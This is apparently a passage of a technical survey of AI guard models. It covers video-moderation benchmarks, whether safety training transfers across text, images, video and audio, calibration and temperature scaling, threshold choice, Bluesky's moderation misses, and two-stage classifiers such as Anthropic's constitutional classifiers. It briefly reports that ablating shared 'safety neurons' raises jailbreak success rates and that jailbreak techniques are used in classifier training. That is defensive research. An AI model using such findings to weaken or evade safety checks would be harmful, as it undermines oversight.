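| Test | SafeWatch (8B) | GuardReasoner-Omni (3B) | GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | Flagging everything, SafeWatch's videos |
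|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 96.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% | about 87% |
| XD-Violence | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 77% |
| FVC | 79.8% | 62.4% | 57.4% | 78% |

SafeWatch leads GuardReasoner-Omni on UCF-Crime and FVC, and the two models are close on XD-Violence. But the two teams used different selections of videos. Nearly nine in ten of the UCF-Crime videos in SafeWatch's test were harmful, compared with roughly half in GuardReasoner-Omni's. SafeWatch's selection seems to have included only about 15 harmless videos, too few to measure its false positive rate reliably.

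The result on FVC is weaker than it looks, because neither SafeWatch nor GuardReasoner-Omni-7B separated fake videos from genuine ones well. SafeWatch's published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test of 99 videos in which it caught 72 of the 77 fakes but also flagged 15 of the 22 genuine videos. On those counts, its detection rate for fakes was 25 percentage points higher than its false positive rate, and its accuracy was only two points higher than if it had flagged every video. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B's published scores imply that its detection rate was at most 19 points higher than its false positive rate, whatever the mix of videos in its test.

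GuardReasoner-Omni may have trained on some videos from the Fake Video Corpus (FVC), so lack of exposure to that dataset may not explain its low score there. Zhu and colleagues don't list FVC among their training sources, but they do list SafeWatch-Bench, which includes videos from FVC. SafeWatch probably trained on some FVC videos too. Its results on FVC and XD-Violence, another source of SafeWatch-Bench, are therefore poor evidence that it generalises to new sources, although Chen and colleagues present them as evidence of this.

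The low scores more likely come from the task itself. A genuine video of a flood becomes misinformation when someone posts it with the wrong date or place, even if the frames are unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that guard models cannot check facts directly and say that SafeWatch relies on cues in the video. Such cues may help detect clumsy editing, but checking a date or place requires information from outside the video.

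### Footage of a crime

Qwen3-Omni had an F1 of 0 on UCF-Crime, 0.3 on XD-Violence and 4.6 on FVC, but it scored 69.9 on a test that pairs videos with written text. The instruction it received is therefore a likelier cause of the low scores than a general inability to process video. The model was told to judge whether a user's request and an AI system's response were harmful, and a surveillance clip on its own contains neither. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built for conversations, scored 8.2 on UCF-Crime and 77.0 on the test with text. Llama Guard 3 Vision had a similar problem with images that came without a conversation.

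SafeWatch's comparison supports this explanation. InternVL2-8B flagged none of the violent videos in XD-Violence, so its F1 was 0. Yet its average precision, which measures how well a model's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, was 96 out of 100, while a random ranking would get about 77 on those videos. The model evidently detected signs of violence but did not classify them as a violation. GPT-4o, which received written policies covering violence and illegal activity, had an F1 of 93.2 on UCF-Crime. Neither result is for Qwen3-Omni, but both suggest that the question a model is given matters as much as its ability to recognise the event.

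Footage of a crime can also be correctly classified as safe. UCF-Crime's labels record whether something abnormal happens in a video, not whether a platform should remove it. A shop owner might post a recording of a burglary to identify the thief, and a news site might show a street fight. A guard model trained on these labels learns to treat the event itself as harmful and could flag both videos. An operator can separate the two judgements by asking first whether a video shows a crime, then whether posting it breaks the platform's rules.

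## Whether training in one medium carries over to another

Labelled images, audio and video are scarcer than labelled text, so developers would like a guard model to apply what it learns from text to the other media. This would work if the model represented harm similarly in every medium. A written threat and a recording of someone speaking it would then produce similar activations, and training on the written threat would teach the model to flag both. Transfer between languages seems to work this way.

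Shieldstral's developers rely on safety training in text carrying over to images. According to *Shieldstral*, 4.5 million image samples, a tenth of the number of public text samples, were enough to connect safety concepts learned from text with what a picture shows. But the developers did not publish results for a version trained only on the images, so it is unclear how much the text helped.

Research on other tasks has had mixed results. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) describes models that learned visual tasks from text alone. They used a pair of encoders already trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so they could train on text vectors and later take picture vectors as input. Their results were generally close to those of versions trained on images.

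*Lost in the Grid* (2026) reports a case where almost nothing carried over. The researchers trained two copies of the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 20,000 questions about puzzle boards, one with the boards as text and the other with them as images. Each copy answered questions about positions perfectly in its own medium, but the text-trained copy scored 20.8% on images and the image-trained copy scored 25.8% on text. Harm detection may transfer better, because reading a position depends on the exact layout of the input, while judging harm depends more on its overall meaning.

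### Leaving one medium out

Zhu, Wen and colleagues tested transfer between media with OmniGuard. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts text, images, video and audio, on more than 210,000 samples. Each sample had a safety label, any categories of harm, and an explanation written by another model that was given the label. Judging by the sizes of the source datasets, about 60% of the samples were text, 24% video, 9% audio and 6% images.

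They then trained four more versions, each without one of the media, and tested every version on all four. In the table below, "seen" media were in the training data and "unseen" media were not. The last two columns give average F1 from the paper's main tests for the 7-billion-parameter model before any safety training and for the full OmniGuard.

| Medium | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Base model | Full OmniGuard |
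|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 | 56.3 | 75.2 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | 54.8 | 65.8 |

The paper's averages of 81.8 for seen media and 79.4 for unseen media cover only text, images and video. Including audio, which had the lowest scores, lowers them to about 77.5 and 75.8. The gap is small either way, and Zhu, Wen and colleagues conclude that OmniGuard learned representations of harm that do not depend on the medium.

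The text row is also hard to interpret. The full model's F1 on text was 77.2 and its accuracy was 88.0, but the leave-one-out results give an F1 of 88.1 and an accuracy of 80.1. The two measures may be swapped, in which case F1 on text was 80.1 when training included text and 77.4 when it didn't. If the printed order is right, the text tests in this experiment must have contained many more harmful items than those in the main comparison. The text scores therefore can't be compared with the base model's 66.6.

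### What the small gap shows

The gap between seen and unseen media would also be small if safety training did nothing, so the comparison with the base model matters more. That comparison is clearest for images, where the version trained without still images scored 76.8, about 20 points above the base model. Training on the other media therefore evidently helped. But this version also scored higher than the full OmniGuard, which was trained on images too. Extra training data should not lower the score, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way, and the 20-point gain is approximate.

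Images were also not entirely new to that version, because its training data still included about 60,000 videos. A model that has learned to flag a fight in a video frame has learned most of what it needs to flag a photograph of a fight. The result is good evidence of transfer from video to images, but it provides little evidence about transfer from text to images.

Text and audio overlap in a similar way. One of the two audio tests, WildGuard-TTS, is a spoken copy of WildGuard's test prompts, and the version trained without audio had still trained on WildGuard's written prompts. Zhu, Wen and colleagues noticed that the version trained without text did worse on WildGuard-TTS, which lowered the average for seen audio to just below the average for unseen audio. So training on text helps a model judge the same kind of request when it is read aloud. The paper gives only the average of the two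 tests, so it is unknown whether training on text also helps with MuTox's recordings of real speech. Neither test shows whether a model trained on text could recognise a threatening tone or a gunshot.

A stricter test would leave both images and video out of training, so that the model had no visual examples of harm. Leaving out both text and speech would remove the examples of harmful language, although the model would still read written instructions and learn from written explanations.

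Even a large gain in that test would not prove that the model had transferred a concept of harm, because fine-tuning in any medium also teaches the answer format, the policy and how readily to flag content. The base model may already recognise a violent picture without labelling it unsafe, as InternVL2-8B did with violent videos. To separate these effects, researchers could measure how well the model ranks harmful images above harmless ones before and after training on other media. If F1 improved but the ranking did not, training had mainly moved the threshold for flagging.

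### Labels and explanations

Zhu, Wen and colleagues also trained a version of OmniGuard on labels alone, without the explanations. As on audio, the version with explanations had a slightly higher average F1 on text, images and video, by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

The difference between training on labels alone and training with explanations was larger for inputs that combine media. On three tests that pair written text with images, video or audio, training with explanations made the model more accurate than the base model every time, while training on labels alone made it less accurate on the video and audio tests. The two tests where label-only training lowered accuracy used combinations missing from OmniGuard's training data, which included about 2,200 pairs of text and images but none of text with video or audio.

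Explanations might help because they describe harm in words, whatever the medium. If the explanations for a violent video and a violent request both mention an attack on a person, training on them could lead the model to represent the two inputs similarly. A label provides much less information connecting them.

However, the paper reports only accuracy for these three tests, its stated practice for tests that contain only unsafe items. The version trained on explanations may interpret combined inputs better or may simply flag more of them, and testing on harmless pairs would show which.

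### Guard models trained mainly on one kind of input

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on 1.5 million samples, none of which was text alone. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 83.7 on four text-only tests, slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard-8B's 82.5. This mainly shows that the model can still judge text when the picture is missing, rather than that training on images carries over to text. The model had seen plenty of harmful text in training, because about 1.27 million of the samples pair an image with a written request, and many of those also include a written answer. Qwen3Guard, which reads only text, also helped to label the samples.

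Transfer from text to images looks weaker. Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 averaged 74.4 on the same text tests but scored 26.4 and 18.3 on two tests of images without text. Llama Guard 3 Vision averaged 71.7 on text but scored 0 on images. In *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 was 0.25 out of 100 on pictures of weapons and about 19 on pictures of violence. SingGuard's developers concluded that guard models need to be trained on a balanced set of images as well as on conversations about images. The lack of a conversation probably explains part of these failures, but the models' ability to detect dangerous written requests did not prevent them.

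Images and video are closer to each other. Zhu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model for text and images, on sampled video frames. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 86.3 on XD-Violence, where a program that flagged everything would score between about 74 and 78. GuardReasoner-Omni, whose training data included videos from that dataset, scored 95.9. On SafeSora, which pairs videos with text, GuardReasoner-VL scored 43.2 and GuardReasoner-Omni scored 57.9. Training on still images therefore seems to carry over to video when a single frame shows the harm, and training on video helps further.

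An operator could try to avoid the problem by having another model describe each image in words and giving the description to a text guard model. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) tested this with three text guard models, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. The paper's own 3-billion-parameter model, which took the images themselves as input, did better than all three on each of four tests. It had also been trained for this particular task, so the use of descriptions may not account for the whole difference.

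### Shared signals for refusing

Several teams have looked for a shared representation of harm inside general-purpose models. Most of their experiments measure whether a model refuses a dangerous request or answers it safely, not whether it labels the request correctly. A model can recognise harm and still comply, so these results are only indirect evidence about guard models.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely in 98.3% of cases when the text expressed the harm, but in only 53.3% when the text was harmless and the danger came from the image. In 37% of 200 failures, the model overlooked the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the relevant object but missed why it mattered, for example by giving advice on swapping the parts of a gun.

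They then tried to transfer the safety signal from text. They took the model's average activations on harmful texts that it refused and subtracted its average activations on risky image-and-text inputs that it answered. Adding this difference to the activations for other risky image-and-text inputs made the model more likely to refuse. The two kinds of input therefore seem to share at least the later steps that lead to a refusal, but the image does not trigger those steps strongly enough.

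Adding the same numbers also made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions about images, but in some layers the effect was much larger on risky inputs. This difference suggests that the model had detected some of the danger in the image, whereas an equal effect on all inputs would have shown only that the researchers had found a way to make the model refuse. Xiao and colleagues trained the added numbers further to increase the difference.

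In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) listed the neurons (the individual units in a layer) that contributed most on harmful requests, separately for text, images and audio. They removed from each list the neurons that also contributed most on ordinary requests, then kept only those on all three lists. Switching off these shared neurons raised the attack success rate from 29.1% to 45.2% in a Qwen model and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by at most about one point. Switching off the shared neurons hardly changed scores on a test of general ability, so they seem to matter for safety in particular.

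But the harmful image and audio requests that Yu and colleagues used to find these neurons also contained text. Some neurons may be on all three lists because they respond to that text. Repeating the search with images and recordings without text would show how many neurons the media really share.

Training on text does not necessarily strengthen the signal for images. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), general-purpose models fine-tuned on images resisted image-based attacks better than those fine-tuned on text. The paper attributes this to text training leaving the part of the model that processes images unchanged. This result, too, concerns how models respond, not how they classify.

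### Classifying shared representations

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, did study classification. Their system has the same name as the guard model by Zhu, Wen and colleagues but is separate from it. Like SIREN, it trains only a small classifier on a frozen model's activations. To choose a layer, Verma and colleagues calculated a score from pairs such as images and their captions:

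U = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

If matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.5, U is 0.3. A layer that gave every input nearly the same activations would have high similarity for both kinds of pair and a U close to 0. U was highest at layer 22 of 28 for images and captions in one model, and at layer 21 of 32 for speech and transcripts in another. So these models represent the same content similarly across media, especially in their later layers.

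Classifiers trained on these layers detected harmful requests with an average accuracy of 88.3% for images and 93.1% for audio. The image tests seem to contain only harmful requests, which would make the 88.3% a measure of recall only. Neither score shows transfer between media, because Verma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each medium, on examples in that medium. They did test transfer between languages, and a classifier trained on half of 73 languages and ciphers averaged 81.9% on the others, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same half.

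The same method could test transfer between media directly. A researcher could train the classifier on written descriptions of harmful and harmless scenes, using the layer where the model's representations of images and their captions are most alike, and then test it on pictures of such scenes without any text. High recall with few false alarms would show that the model's shared representation of text and images covers harm as well as general content.

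## Turning scores into decisions

An operator has to decide what happens to content at each level of a guard model's score. A platform might delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator, and leave the rest alone. These thresholds are easier to choose if the scores can be read as probabilities, meaning that about 95 of every 100 posts scored 0.95 are harmful.

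### Measuring calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted verdicts into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

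Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and n is the total. With two labels, confidence is the probability of the label that the model chose, so it is never below 50%. Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts:

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 42 (84%) | 14 points |

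The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 11 points. This model is overconfident, because its average confidence is 85% but only 74% of its verdicts are correct.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that binning understates the true calibration error, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. If half the verdicts in a bin had 52% confidence and were right 68% of the time, and the other half had 68% confidence and were right 52% of the time, average confidence and accuracy would both be 60%, and the bin's gap would be zero. Small samples inflate the estimate, since chance alone creates gaps.

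Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found that they tended to be overconfident. On WildGuard's test prompts, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Even the best-calibrated models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on responses. Guo and colleagues suggest that neural networks in general become overconfident because training can still reduce the loss by making a network more confident after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

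### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw values by a single number, T, before turning them into probabilities. For a guard model that compares "yes" with "no", the score becomes:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no) / T))

If the gap between the two values is 4, the score is 0.98 with T at 1 and 0.88 with T at 2. If the gap is −4, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Scaling moves every score towards 0.5 but never past it, so the items stay in the same order and no label changes at a threshold of 0.5. Any other threshold needs adjusting, however. An operator who deletes everything above 0.95 would delete the first item before scaling but keep it afterwards.

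Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 points. They assumed that the labelled examples and the test items came from the same source.

Without that assumption, the benefit nearly disappears. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard model's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other tests. On prompts, WildGuard's average ECE fell only from 14.4 to 14.0, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1. On responses, the ECE of MD Judge, the best-calibrated model, rose from 11.4 to 14.5. They also tried a method that needs no labelled data, which measures the model's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. On prompts, this slightly reduced the error of five of the six guard models but raised WildGuard's by almost ten points.

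Temperature scaling cannot fix every cause of miscalibration. Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge responses that consisted of a single space, which are harmless whatever the user asked. It gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones, so its verdict on the response depended heavily on the prompt.

Like precision, calibration depends on how common harm is. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm on a test set that is half harmful, it means only a 20% chance on a platform where 2.7% of posts are harmful. An operator therefore needs labelled examples from its own traffic, or at least an estimate of how common harm is there. *UniGuard*'s calibration loss, which acts during training, does not remove this need.

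### Ten models on the same items

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, compares both kinds of error with calibration. It has about 1,400 items from seven public test sets, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models judged them all, with these results:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE before scaling | Fitted T | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
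| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.4 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8 | 9.0 | 11.8 |

All six models were overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted the temperatures on half of the items and tested them on the other half, so both halves came from the same sources. That probably explains most of the difference between these gains and the small ones that Liu and colleagues found.

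A model with low calibration error can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B was among the best calibrated before scaling, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items. The average can also hide poor calibration on one class. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything. Temperature scaling pulls scores towards 0.5 from both sides, so it cannot correct a bias towards one label. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to every raw value, which can change labels just as moving the threshold does.

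Part of a model's lean toward one answer comes from the answer format, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest. Swapping the letters of the two answer options could reverse the lean. In one set in Hu's test, the swap cut the share of immoral actions that OLMo-2-7B missed from 80% to 2%, but raised the share of acceptable actions the model flagged from 3% to 73%.

Hu's four guard models judged the same items, except for a set on everyday morality, which guard models are not meant to judge. Their average ECE was 7.6 points for Aegis, 9.2 for WildGuard, 15.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for ShieldGemma, compared with 20.5 for the general-purpose models. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the general-purpose average falls to about 17, so ShieldGemma has no advantage and Llama Guard 3 has only a small one. Aegis and WildGuard did better, but each had trained on data that overlapped with one of the test sets.

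### Sending uncertain items to people

An operator can let the model decide the cases it is confident about and have people review the others. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. For each general-purpose model, Hu removed the half of the items the model was least confident about and measured the error rate on the rest. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo was confident about many of the harmful items it missed, so reviewers would not see them.

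Gemma makes about 17 errors per 100 items, and 13 of them fall in the half that goes to reviewers. If the reviewers always decided correctly, four errors would remain. But few large platforms could have people read half of all posts. When Hu set aside only the least confident fifth, Gemma's error rate on the remaining items was 12.6%.

Temperature scaling cannot improve these results, because it leaves the order of the items unchanged. A better-calibrated measure of confidence can even be worse at picking out likely mistakes. The confidence that the general-purpose models stated as a number from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers, but the probabilities were better at picking out likely mistakes for all six models.

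Hu reports the error rates of guard models, averaged over every possible share of items left to the model. The average was 6.9% for WildGuard, 8.3% for Aegis, 9.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.4% for ShieldGemma, compared with 14.0% for the general-purpose models. Human review would therefore help less with ShieldGemma, which misses many harmful items, including kinds of harm that its policy does not cover.

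### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful item than to flag a harmless one. Hu combines the two kinds of error into a single cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If 2.7% of posts are harmful and both errors have the same cost, OLMo-2-7B's cost is 0.11 and Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.18, both higher than the 0.027 for a program that flags nothing. If a miss is instead ten times as costly as a false alarm, the cost is 0.20 for Qwen, 0.24 for OLMo and 0.27 for the program that flags nothing.

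If the scores are calibrated, an operator can calculate the threshold directly. Flagging an item is worthwhile when its probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful and about 9% when a miss is ten times as harmful. If the model is overconfident, this calculation gives the wrong threshold.

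Qwen3Guard offers a simpler choice, between counting "controversial" items as safe (loose) or unsafe (strict). Zhu and colleagues report these average F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version:

| Setting | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| Strict | 76.4 | 78.5 |

The strict setting can only add flags. F1 equals 2 × harmful items caught ÷ (all harmful items + all flagged items), so the extra flags raise it only if the harmful share of them is more than half the current F1. That threshold is about 42% for prompts and 38% for responses. The scores therefore suggest that fewer than 42% of the "controversial" prompts were labelled harmful, and more than 38% of the "controversial" responses were. These thresholds are approximate because the published scores are averages over several tests.

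A small difference between the two shares can reverse the order, so neither setting is better in general. An operator can check a sample of its own "controversial" items to see how many break its rules, then use the loose setting for prompts and the strict one for responses.

### Harmful posts that Bluesky's rules let through

Bluesky moderates images automatically in two steps. A commercial classifier from Hive scores each image for about a hundred visual concepts, then a program called Automod uses fixed thresholds to turn some of those scores into labels. For example, an image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is at least 0.96.

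In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, with equal numbers for each of nine labels, and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. If the labels were weighted by how often Bluesky used them in 2025, the figure would be about 95%, because most labels are for pornography and the researchers agreed with all of those they checked. They also found 27 harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%.

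To find out why the automatic system missed posts, they took 336 labelled posts with one image each and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They then ran both groups through Hive's classifier and the public version of Automod's rules. The rules flagged 311 of the labelled posts, so they are a good approximation of the system Bluesky uses. They passed 289 of the unlabelled posts, and annotators judged 36 of these harmful:

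- **Scores below the threshold (22 posts).** The classifier gave a relevant concept a score of at least 0.55, but the score did not reach Automod's threshold. The typical shortfall was 0.08 for women's underwear and 0.21 for self-harm, so not all of these were close calls.
- **No rule (14 posts).** The classifier gave a score of at least 0.80 to a concept that Automod ignores, such as "general suggestive". Lowering the existing thresholds would not catch these posts.

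Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22 posts, but Singh and colleagues do not report how many harmless posts score in the same range. Bluesky may have set its thresholds high to avoid false alarms, and all six of the random posts it labelled were harmful. Sending posts that score between 0.55 and the threshold to a stronger model or a person would catch more harm without deleting them automatically.

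Thresholds also explain only a small part of the low recall. Of the 21 harmful posts that Bluesky missed in the random sample, 17 involved harms that its moderators mostly label by hand, such as rudeness and threats. Half of the "rude" labels arrived more than 8.4 days after the post, while the typical delay for pornography was 5.5 seconds. Bluesky missed these 17 posts mainly because it had no automatic check for them or nobody had reported them.

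### Two-stage systems

A two-stage system runs a lightweight check on every item and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger check that takes more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on object detection, in which a lightweight first layer quickly ruled out most negative examples.

If the first check costs c₁ per item, the second costs c₂, and the first passes a share *e* of items to the second, the average cost per item is c₁ + e × c₂. Using both checks is cheaper than running the second on everything only if *e* is below 1 − c₁/c₂, so a single model can be the better choice. In October, Ponak and colleagues announced a guide to making this choice.

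The second stage can remove the first stage's false alarms but cannot recover harmful items the first stage missed. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful items and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Operators therefore set the first threshold low. Shieldstral caught 26 of the 27 harmful posts in a random sample from Bluesky but flagged 34% of all the posts, so it would be a poor moderator on its own but a reasonable first stage. A general-purpose model used as the second stage would then have to check only about a third of the posts.

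### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated the training data from a "constitution", a written list of prohibited kinds of content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each kind. The researchers then translated and paraphrased them, added known jailbreak techniques, and mixed in a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new threat, they can edit the list and generate new data.

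Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned one classifier to check the user's input and another to check Claude's output as it appeared. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, which covered chemical weapons, they added many more permitted topics. They also tried new combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was that the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on ordinary multi-turn conversations. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

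Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute, read everything and passed on about 10%. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which adds almost no compute because Claude produces those activations anyway.

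| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the second stage examined about 5,500 and refused about 50. The system can tolerate false alarms on nearly all the exchanges the probe passes on, because each one uses a little computing time and the user never notices it.

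For those exchanges, the final decision uses a weighted average of the raw scores from the probe (55%) and the classifier (45%). Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, to avoid stopping an answer because of one misleading word.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original's. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from different classifiers, traffic and rules. Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs more directly in a table, where the new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than the 2025 design's, and two intermediate systems refused even less than the new one. The saving in cost is much clearer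 than the improvement in refusals. The newer designs also resisted attack better than the 2025 design in tests where people tried to get past the classifiers.

The two-stage system needs little compute partly because few conversations come near the subject of weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also uses two stages for such risks, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks for the topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. On a social platform, a first stage for insults or sexual content would pass on a much larger share of items, so the second stage would need more compute and moderators might have more to review.
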